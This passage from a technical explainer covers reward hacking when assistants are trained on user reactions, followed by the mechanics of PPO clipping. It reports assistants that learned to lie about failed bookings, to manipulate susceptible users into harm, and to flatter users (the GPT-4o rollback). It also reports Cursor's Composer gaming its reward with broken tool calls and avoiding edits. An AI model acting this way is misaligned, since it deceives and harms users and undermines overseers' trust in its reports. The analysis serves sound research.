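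Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data in their analysis and still predict growing sycophancy if raters prefer agreement strongly enough. They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when users rate replies to their own questions, as in chat logs, because users are likely to share the misconceptions in their questions.

### Simulated users who approve of harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when users reward replies that harm them. The users were simulated by a language model, which read a description of each user and rated the assistant's replies from that user's point of view on a scale from 1 to 10. In most settings this model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the main model trained as the assistant. The rating was used directly as the reward, so there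 was no separate reward model that could mispredict it.

The experiments covered four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or drugs | Support for giving in | Encouraging the user, sometimes with practical tips |
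| Booking assistance | The user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Hiding the failure | Claiming success, or talking the user out of the booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice after which the user tried it and enjoyed it | Leaving out the risks |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | Endorsing even extreme views |

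In each round of training, the current assistant held new conversations with the simulated users. The researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth of these conversations thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then updated the assistant with KTO, the method Liu and colleagues used on praised and criticised replies, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The runs did not use PPO, so they don't test its clipping. Williams and colleagues argue that the problem comes from the feedback rather than the algorithm. In early experiments, training only on the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

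The assistant had been through safety training and at first behaved well in most situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed harmful behaviour. Some of it carried over to situations outside the training data. For example, an assistant trained only on action advice also lied about bookings.

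#### When 2% of users are susceptible

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then mixed these susceptible users with others who rated sound advice higher. Notes at the start of each conversation described the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

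A policy assigns probabilities to replies separately for each conversation. If something in the conversation reveals which kind of user is writing, the policy maximises its reward by giving each kind the replies that kind rates highly. Ratings from the independent 98% of users then do little to discourage harmful replies to the susceptible 2%.

The assistant can learn to identify susceptible users without a description of their character. In one test with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the assistant learned to target the susceptible group even faster. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

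#### Safety data and judge filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the assistant's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since training on user ratings often left the scores unchanged. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training.

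They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, written principles and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting. In booking assistance, it stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often failed to flag this as harmful.

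In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained. The amplification formula suggests one reason, which is that even when the judge lets through only mild encouragement, replies that tend towards encouragement still earn a higher reward, and repeated training can strengthen that tendency.

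Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulation is unrealistic. Their booking tool always failed, and harmful actions in the advice setting led to good experiences. The results are strong evidence that training on user approval can produce targeted manipulation, but they give no estimate of how often it would happen with real customers.

### Follow-up studies from 2026

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. They used GRPO, a successor to PPO, which in their runs compared five replies to the same message. For each model, they measured how much more harmfully it behaved towards susceptible users than towards the rest.

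Larger models showed a smaller gap in therapy talk, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap. In the other two settings, larger models showed a larger gap, with correlations of +0.81 for action advice and +0.72 for political questions. In therapy talk, the model was told that it was a therapist and was given a description of the user's vulnerability. In action advice, it had to infer susceptibility from how strongly the user sought approval in a message. When Eshuijs and colleagues made action advice more like therapy talk in these respects, its correlation moved close to that of therapy talk. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but also pick up subtle signs that a user can be exploited.

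In therapy talk, two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, whereas safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this to how the model samples its own replies. If safety training has made a harmful reply very rare, it will seldom be among the five replies that GRPO compares. Williams and colleagues selected the highest- and lowest-rated of 160 conversations at a time, so a single harmful reply with a top rating was more likely to enter the training data.

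This protection can fail partway through a run. A model with 4 billion parameters showed no gap in the first half of its training on therapy talk, then became more harmful than two smaller models from the same family. The late rise resembles the growth of the false assurance in the table, but one model's curve is not enough to confirm that the cause is the same. The researchers also could not use 100 replies sampled before training to predict which models would become harmful.

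In therapy talk and action advice, some models reached high ratings with little harmful encouragement, and replies that asked the user a question also tended to earn higher ratings. Training therefore amplifies a rare harmful shortcut less when harmless ways of raising the score are common and well rewarded.

Newer models can also exploit vulnerable customers without any training on user reactions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers towards an option that the model would not normally recommend. Fourteen models followed the instructions, and 12 used a customer's distress or money problems as an argument. In one conversation, a customer said that money was extremely tight, and the model advised them to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. The instructions caused this behaviour, so the experiment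 doesn't show that reinforcement learning would produce it. But it shows that many current models can already write such replies, which a flawed reward could make more common.

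## What happened when deployed assistants were trained on user reactions

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each described what happened when they trained an assistant on real users' reactions. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Meta gives figures for three versions of its model, OpenAI explains a failed release without publishing its training settings, and Cursor describes two faults and how it fixed them in a short article.

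### Meta: farewells that earned hearts

Meta's method, which Han and colleagues call Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (RLUF), used the heart, or "Love reaction", as its signal, though users rarely gave one. To check their reward model for hearts, they used it to score the replies of ten earlier versions of the chatbot to 10,000 fixed prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts they had produced in A/B tests. None of these versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the check could not cover replies that become common only after such training.

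The policy started as Llama 3 70B, an instruction-trained model. Separate reward models scored helpfulness, safety and hearts, each on its own set of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Training ran for about 10,000 steps, using the highest-scoring of four replies to each prompt and a KL penalty. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

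| Weight on hearts | Average heart score | Hearts in the A/B test | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The baseline earned about 1,000 hearts per million prompts. The other two versions earned 97 more (95% confidence interval 7 to 187) and 280 more (187 to 374). Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one user can send many prompts, so the smaller gain is less certain than its interval suggests.

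Both versions trained on hearts tended to close conversations. They ended about half as many replies with a question such as "How can I help you further?" When a user repeatedly typed gibberish, the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye each time. This tendency came from the training data, where farewells were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart reaction.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3, because they saw no repeated farewells at 0.1. Their own data suggest it was already visible at 0.1. More than 60% of the total rise in "bye" had happened by then, though only about a third of the rise in hearts had. In one of their sample replies, the 0.1 version answers a user's greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wishes them a wonderful day.

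The farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If the new farewells were also twice as likely as an average message to earn a heart, raising their share by 2.1 percentage points would raise the number of hearts by about 2%, but hearts rose by 28%. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, which Han and colleagues found the most noticeable change. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Someone who wants company may be better off with a warmer assistant, so part of this gain may be a real improvement. Other changes are harder to defend. For example, when a user said that their day was going badly, the baseline asked what was on their mind, but the version trained on hearts offered a list of resources instead.

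The fall in the helpfulness score is also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues describe the change from 1.53 to 1.28 as a 16% loss, but percentage changes in Bradley–Terry scores mean little because the scores have no natural zero. On this scale, a gap of 0.25 means that a rater would prefer the baseline's reply 56% of the time. Some of the loss may have come from cutting helpfulness's weight in training from 70% of the total to 54%. A run with an unrelated third reward would have shown how much of the loss this explained.

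#### What held the habit back

The best-of-four method could have spread the farewells much faster. When 0.72% of replies contain "bye", about 2.8% of groups of four contain at least one. If that reply were always selected, the policy would train on farewells for 2.8% of prompts after one round, and the share would grow again in the next. The version with the higher weight had reached only 2.8% after thousands of steps, so something limited the increase. It may have been the KL penalty or the training on other prompts, or the reward model may have scored farewells higher only in some conversations. Han and colleagues do not report the strength of the penalty or a run without it, so we can't tell from their results which of these explanations is right.

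They found the habit by reading replies from the three versions side by side and counting the word "bye". They say this kind of inspection does not scale and misses subtler changes. Judged by the A/B test alone, the version with the most farewells would have looked best.

To limit the problem, they tried several weights and chose a moderate one. They also propose, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. In their set-up, replies to prompts in the heart set were ranked by the heart score alone, so the helpfulness score could not lower the rank of a misplaced goodbye. With the proposed condition, a farewell could still earn a reward when the user was leaving, but probably not in reply to a greeting.

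### OpenAI: a more agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations.

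OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

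An invented example shows how changes that look harmless can add up. A customer wrongly insists that her warranty covers a cracked screen. Correcting her scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on votes, while agreeing with her scores 0.5 and 0.9. When votes make up 10% of the total weight, the correction wins by 0.76 to 0.54. One training change raises that weight to 25%, and the correction still wins, by 0.70 to 0.60. A second change of the same size raises it to 40%, and agreement wins by 0.66 to 0.64. A team that tested each change separately, starting from 10%, would have approved both. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

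#### The tests before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Those tests measure votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it.

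Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI A/B tested several versions of the update, and users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

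#### The rollback

Users complained as soon as the update came out. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. CTV News reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, that day called the recent versions "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that evening, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

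Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found "the culprit" to be too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. That is a firmer conclusion than OpenAI's own, and another finding they report counts against it. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March and was among those that Altman had called sycophantic, but the company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. If that version was already sycophantic without the new vote-based reward, the reward cannot be the whole cause, though it may have made an existing tendency worse. OpenAI was also using votes in some form before April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, describes them as a regular part of how it shapes its models, and says that this update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

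OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it also scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model in an offline evaluation where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

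These figures are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of the new reward, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. A sycophancy score is also a proxy, and a model could learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects. OpenAI also still had commercial reasons to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

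### Cursor: avoiding a bad score

In March 2026, Cursor published an account by Jackson and colleagues of how it trained its coding assistant, Composer, during live use. Programmers usually react within an hour of receiving an edit. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways Composer learned to avoid negative rewards.

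Composer first gamed its reward by sending broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded those examples from the training data. If a success earns +1 and a failure −1, a task that Composer completes one time in five earns −0.6 per attempt on average. A discarded example effectively scores 0, which is better. On a task that Composer completes four times in five, an attempt averages +0.6, so a broken call would score worse, which explains why the habit appeared on hard tasks. Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate, but this scoring would reinforce them whether or not Composer planned them. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, Composer scores better on average by attempting even the hard task.

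The other fault was that Composer learned to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some requests are ambiguous, so a few more questions might have been an improvement. But the reward function gave Composer no incentive to stop there, and the share of replies containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

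Meta's training had the opposite effect on questions, because ending a reply with a question made users less likely to give it a heart. A general rule about how many questions an assistant should ask would therefore not have detected both faults. Each company had to compare its assistant's behaviour with what its own reward encouraged.

Cursor's main measure of success could also have hidden the second fault. Suppose programmers make 100 requests. A safe edit is possible for 80 of them, and 90% of those edits survive in the code. The other 20 need risky edits, of which 40% survive. If Composer makes an edit for every request, 80% of its edits survive. If it answers the 20 difficult requests with questions instead, 90% survive, but it completes eight fewer tasks. Cursor's published figure has this weakness only if it counts surviving edits per edit rather than per request. Cursor also tracked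 how often Composer edited at all, which is a good safeguard in either case.

#### What the technical reports add

Cursor has published more about its training on simulated coding tasks than about the live loop. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an algorithm close to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. Unlike standard GRPO, the algorithm doesn't divide the advantage by the spread of rewards among the attempts at a task, because dividing by it would magnify trivial differences when all the attempts are equally correct. The model never trains on the same task twice.

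The algorithm includes a KL term, but the description does not mention clipping. To estimate the KL divergence from samples, many open-source programs use (r − 1) − ln r, where r is a sample's probability under the comparison model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. This is accurate when the two models are similar, but a single sample with r = 1,000 adds 992 to the estimate. Cursor uses −ln r, to which the same sample contributes −6.9, so that rare samples do not dominate the estimate when the models differ more.

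Neither this term nor the main reward prevented unwanted habits in the simulated tasks. Composer 2 began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at one stage it used no tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits during training and added rewards to discourage them.

A penalty for one bad action can also have little effect in a long task. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out that one faulty tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint to those it gives with it. Composer 2.5 still found new shortcuts in its simulated tasks. When asked to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted, it once recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. These tasks used automatic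 tests as the reward rather than user reactions, but the case suggests that closing known loopholes does not stop a more capable model from finding others.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulation, but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users object when their work isn't done. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and developers can treat each attempted hack as a bug report.

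The GPT-4o update supports part of this argument. Within days, users publicly identified a fault that OpenAI's offline evaluations had missed. But they did so through complaints, while the votes, preferences and return visits in the A/B test had all favoured the update. An automatic loop that used only the A/B test signals would have continued in the same direction. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, it could have produced nine more versions between the completed release on Friday and the decision to withdraw it on Sunday.

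Cursor's own faults fit the argument only loosely. Discarding the broken tool calls had removed users' reactions to them from the training data, and it was Cursor's monitoring that revealed the needless questions. Both faults did serve as bug reports once developers had found them. A higher reward means a better model only if the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking occurs when it doesn't.

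Users are also less likely to object to harm they can't see. A programmer soon finds out that an edit has broken the program, but flattery may feel like good service. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the first warnings about ChatGPT came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received enthusiastic emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Their reporting does not show that training on votes caused these crises, but the emails suggest that some of the users at greatest risk would have rated the assistant highly.

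Such users are also too few to affect average ratings much. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Even if all of them had reacted badly to an update, the overall approval rate would hardly have changed. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned to target a susceptible 2% of users, and a company that looked only at average ratings would have had little chance of noticing.

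### The part played by clipping and the KL penalty

None of the three companies compared training with and without clipping or a KL penalty. Meta used a KL penalty but not PPO. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update do not name the algorithm or mention clipping or a KL penalty. Cursor reports a KL term for its simulated tasks but doesn't say, in its article on live training, whether it uses one there too.

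Meta's three versions come closest to a comparison. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty divides the reward by β, so tripling a reward's weight has the same effect as cutting β to a third. The increase in farewells between the versions with heart-reward weights of 0.1 and 0.3 is therefore roughly what one would expect from weakening the penalty. The match is inexact because Meta trained on other rewards at the same time and did not use the optimiser that the formula assumes. The comparison also doesn't show how common the farewells would have become with no penalty.

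Meta chose a lower weight, OpenAI withdrew its update and later added a reward against sycophancy, and Cursor changed how it scored broken requests and missing edits. None of them reports having first tried a tighter limit on the policy's movement, so these fixes don't show whether one would have helped. To measure the effect of such a limit, a company would have to train the same model on the same reactions at several values of β or ε and count the farewells, the flattery or the missing edits in each version.

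## How PPO clipping limits a single update

Clipping applies while training turns version 41 of the shop's assistant into version 42, using a batch of replies that version 41 wrote. Writing and scoring replies takes a lot of computation, so developers prefer to make several adjustments from each batch. But the scores are for version 41's replies, so they become less reliable for training the policy with each adjustment.

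### Why one batch supports only a small change

Training reweights the old replies to estimate how well the adjusted policy would score. If the adjusted policy is twice as likely as the old one to write a certain reply, that reply counts twice. The weight is the probability ratio, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average of ratio × advantage.

The estimate is good only when the policy changes little. Suppose version 41 wrote a certain reply twice in 1,000, and the adjusted policy would write it 20% of the time. The ratio is 100, so two scores stand in for 200 replies, and a mistake in either score badly distorts the estimate. Each token also depends on the tokens before it, so if the adjusted policy opens with an apology where version 41 gave a tracking number, the batch has few examples of what follows an apology.

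Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, showed that the reweighted estimate has the right value and the right slope at the sampling policy. A small enough step that raises the estimate therefore also raises the actual average reward. To find out how small, they derived a limit on the error. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to language models:

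actual improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2 × R × T × (T − 1) × D²

Here R is the largest absolute reward a reply can earn, and T is the number of tokens in the longest reply. D is the largest total variation divergence at any point in any reply, where the divergence is the share of probability that the update moves from some next tokens to others. For replies of 200 tokens and rewards of at most 1, keeping the last term below 0.1 requires a D below 0.0011, so the update could shift no next-token distribution by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

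Training at that pace would be very slow. Schulman and colleagues had the same problem with their original bound, so their algorithm, TRPO, uses a looser limit, δ, that the developer chooses. It maximizes the reweighted estimate while keeping the average of KL(sampling policy ‖ policy) below δ. To stay within that limit, TRPO has to calculate how the divergence curves as the model's parameters change, which is complicated and scales badly to large networks. Two years later, Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO, which was meant to achieve similar stability with ordinary gradients (the directions in which small parameter changes raise the objective fastest).

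The theory promises improvement only in the learned reward, so a safe step in TRPO's sense can still be a step towards more vouchers.

### The clipped objective, case by case

For each token in the batch, PPO tries to raise

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where r is the probability ratio and A the advantage. The clip function leaves a ratio inside the range alone and replaces one outside it with the nearest limit. The table works this out for ε = 0.2, with advantages of +1 and −1.

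| Advantage | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Smaller of the two | Effect of this token on the next adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Pulls the ratio back up |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Pushes the ratio up |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Pushes the ratio down |
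| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Pulls the ratio back down |

The gradient is zero once a good token has become more than 20% more likely, or a bad one more than 20% less likely, because the objective then stays at 1.2 or −0.8 (for advantages of 1 and −1) even if the ratio moves further. If the ratio has left the range in the wrong direction, perhaps because updates for other tokens moved it, the gradient keeps its full size and pushes the ratio back.

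That correction depends on taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values. When Wang, He and colleagues (2019) used the clipped value alone in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, training failed on all their simulated robot tasks. Without the unclipped value, a ratio that had moved past the clipping limit in the wrong direction had no gradient to bring it back.

Every ratio starts at 1, so clipping cannot affect the first adjustment made from a batch. If a company makes only one adjustment per batch, clipping has no effect, whatever the value of ε.

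The original tests used seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit on the update, it averaged −0.39, mainly because it did very badly on one task. The best version with a KL penalty measured from the sampling policy averaged 0.74.

### Why ratios still leave the range

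A token with zero gradient stops contributing to the update, but its probability can still change because other tokens' gradients adjust the same parameters. Suppose 60 replies in the batch contain the phrase "everything is settled", all with positive advantages. In one reply the phrase's ratio has reached 1.3, so it contributes no gradient there. In the other 59 the ratio is still below 1.2, and the updates that raise it in those replies will probably raise it in the first one too.

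Wang and colleagues state a theorem that if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves a clipped ratio further out, a small enough step along that gradient will move the ratio further out. They checked a million samples from their control tasks and found that the gradient met this condition for 25–45% of the samples, depending on the task. Optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps can also move a clipped ratio further out.

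Their next theorem is that the KL divergence can grow without limit even when the ratio of the sampled action stays in range. For example, suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the batch contains only the first. After the update, the first token's probability is still 50%, a ratio of exactly 1, but the second has fallen to 0.01% and the third has risen to 49.99%. The KL divergence, with the sampling policy as the first argument, is 3.2 nats, and it would rise further as the second token's probability approached zero. Clipping would not prevent this, because it depends only on the ratio of the sampled token. With many samples from the same context, the batch would probably include the other two tokens as well, but in a long chat reply most contexts occur only once in a batch.

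Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, point out that TRPO's theory rests on total variation, which cannot exceed 1. They prove that if the ratios of all possible actions stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, an update could move at most 20% of the probability in any situation. Clipping would therefore reliably limit an update if it kept the ratios in that range.

PPO clipping doesn't keep the probability ratio, which is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, within the clipping range. On a simulated four-legged robot, with ε = 0.1 and a learning rate that shrank during training, measured ratios ranged from about 0.007 to about 4.48, though the clipping range was 0.9 to 1.1. They grew further with each extra pass over the same batch. Wang and colleagues used an upper limit of 1.2 and found maximum ratios above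 4 on all their robot tasks. On three tasks, more than 30% of ratios were out of range at the end of an update.

Clipping still restrained the policy in those experiments. When Wang and colleagues widened the range to ε = 0.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios grew much further and performance collapsed. All these measurements date from before 2025 and come from small networks controlling simulated bodies, so the numbers do not carry over to chat assistants, but the reasoning does, because it depends only on shared parameters and on the fact that clipping checks sampled actions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that in GRPO on language models, too, the clipped objective sets no hard bound on how much the parameters change.

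### How permitted steps add up

Even if every ratio stayed in range, the permitted changes would compound from batch to batch, as they did for the voucher. A much rarer reply takes only a little longer to become common. If a single-token reply starts at 2% and every update multiplies its probability by 1.2, the upper limit of the range, its probability after 21 updates is 2% × 1.2²¹, or about 92%.

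A narrower range delays this. It takes about 40 updates with ε = 0.1 and about 385 with ε = 0.01, which is still few for a training run of several thousand. In the earlier double-charge example, smaller steps would take the policy through the same brief improvement and decline, but later.

Most replies have many tokens, and PPO clips each token separately. If a reply has a 2% probability and one update makes ten of its tokens 20% more likely, the whole reply becomes 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as likely, which raises its probability to 12%. A second such update would raise it to 77%. The single-token calculation therefore understates how quickly a whole reply can become common under clipping.

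Clipping limits the effect of random reward errors more than that of systematic ones. Suppose noise in the scores raises the probability of the 2% reply in ten updates and lowers it in ten others, with the ratio reaching the edge of the range each time. The probability ends at 2% × 1.2¹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰ = 1.3%, not far from where it began. If a flaw in the reward raises the reply's score in every batch, its probability keeps rising. Clipping only slows that rise, though this gives the company more versions to inspect before the reply becomes dominant.

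### How often language-model training reaches the limit

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) measured PPO clipping in training with a reward model based on human preferences, the kind of training that most resembles learning from chat logs. On average, PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss in each batch for every dataset and model they tried, and turning clipping off made no meaningful difference to how the reward rose. They attribute this to starting from a pre-trained language model, which already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. Its updates are therefore gentler than those of a robot controller that starts from random behaviour.

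Their runs kept the KL penalty against the reference model. If a company's training looks similar, clipping probably does little to restrain its policy, and a stable run without reward hacking isn't evidence that ε is well chosen.

Later measurements vary more. *DCPO* (2025) tracked the share of clipped tokens while training Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With GRPO, the share rose during training for the two smaller models and fell for the two larger ones. With DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO with a wider upper clipping range, the share rose for all four.

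Many of the tokens a trained model writes can never reach the upper clipping limit. After about 60 training steps, roughly 95% of the tokens that one 7-billion-parameter model wrote had a probability above 0.9. Because no probability can exceed 1, the probability of such a token can grow by a factor of at most 1.11, which is below the limit of 1.2.

#### Ratios that start away from 1

The clipped share can also be high for a reason unrelated to learning. Companies often generate replies with a fast serving program and compute gradients with a separate training program. These programs round numbers differently, so the same model gives slightly different probabilities in each. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared the two before any update. When the serving program stored the model's weights in an 8-bit format, 10.7% of sampled tokens had ratios more than 0.2 away from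 1, so up to a tenth of the batch could lose its gradient at the first adjustment. With BF16, a common 16-bit format, 2.9–3.9% of tokens had ratios more than 0.1 away from 1. With FP16, another 16-bit format, almost all ratios were within 0.05 of 1.

#### One ratio for the whole reply

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which computes one ratio for each reply and clips whole replies. This ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it changes very little. If one token in a 200-token reply doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, the ratio is only 1.0035. The clipping range must therefore be much narrower than for individual tokens. A 200-token reply reaches the upper limit when the whole reply has become about 8% more likely with ε = 0.0004, compared with nearly 7 quadrillion times more likely with ε = 0.2.

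GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned more from the same amount of training, which its developers take as a sign that single-token ratios are noisy. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) found that, at ε = 0.0004, GSPO clipped an average of 9.5% of replies, with a range of 0% to 17.2% over the run. Training stayed stable throughout, so a clipped share that would be alarming for another algorithm can be normal for GSPO.

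### Rare and common tokens

PPO clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so the change it allows is proportional to the old probability. In an example from Qi and colleagues, one token rises from 0.01% to 1%. Its ratio is 100, far outside the clipping range, although its probability has risen by only about one percentage point. Another token falls from 99% to 80%, a drop of 19 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the range. They argue that PPO therefore slows harmless changes to rare tokens and allows changes to common ones that can destabilise training.

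The underlying problem is that PPO estimates the change in a whole distribution from one token. Total variation is half the average of |r − 1| over all the tokens the sampling policy might write, but PPO uses the value for only one sampled token. This may be good enough with a handful of possible actions, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely.

This bias can both help and hinder efforts to limit reward hacking. A shortcut that depends on a token with a probability of 0.01% needs at least 26 updates at the upper limit to reach 1%, which gives developers some time. Once the token has reached 50%, three more updates at the limit take it past 83%, above which the limit can no longer restrict its growth. A safeguard that the assistant follows 99% of the time, such as asking for confirmation before cancelling an order, can fall to 79% in one update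 without any clipping if it depends on a single token.

#### Raising the upper limit

DAPO's Clip-Higher helps rare tokens grow faster by raising the upper limit, typically to 1.28, while leaving the lower one at 0.8. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) adopts it so that the probability of unlikely tokens can rise more freely and the model does not settle too early on a narrow set of replies. The same implementation drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that long reasoning can benefit from moving away from the starting model, and relies on clipping for stability.

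That choice suits problems with checkable answers better than it suits chat logs. With the higher limit, the token that starts at 0.01% can reach 1% in 19 updates instead of 26, whether it begins a better explanation or a false assurance. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective opposes the policy's cumulative drift across updates.

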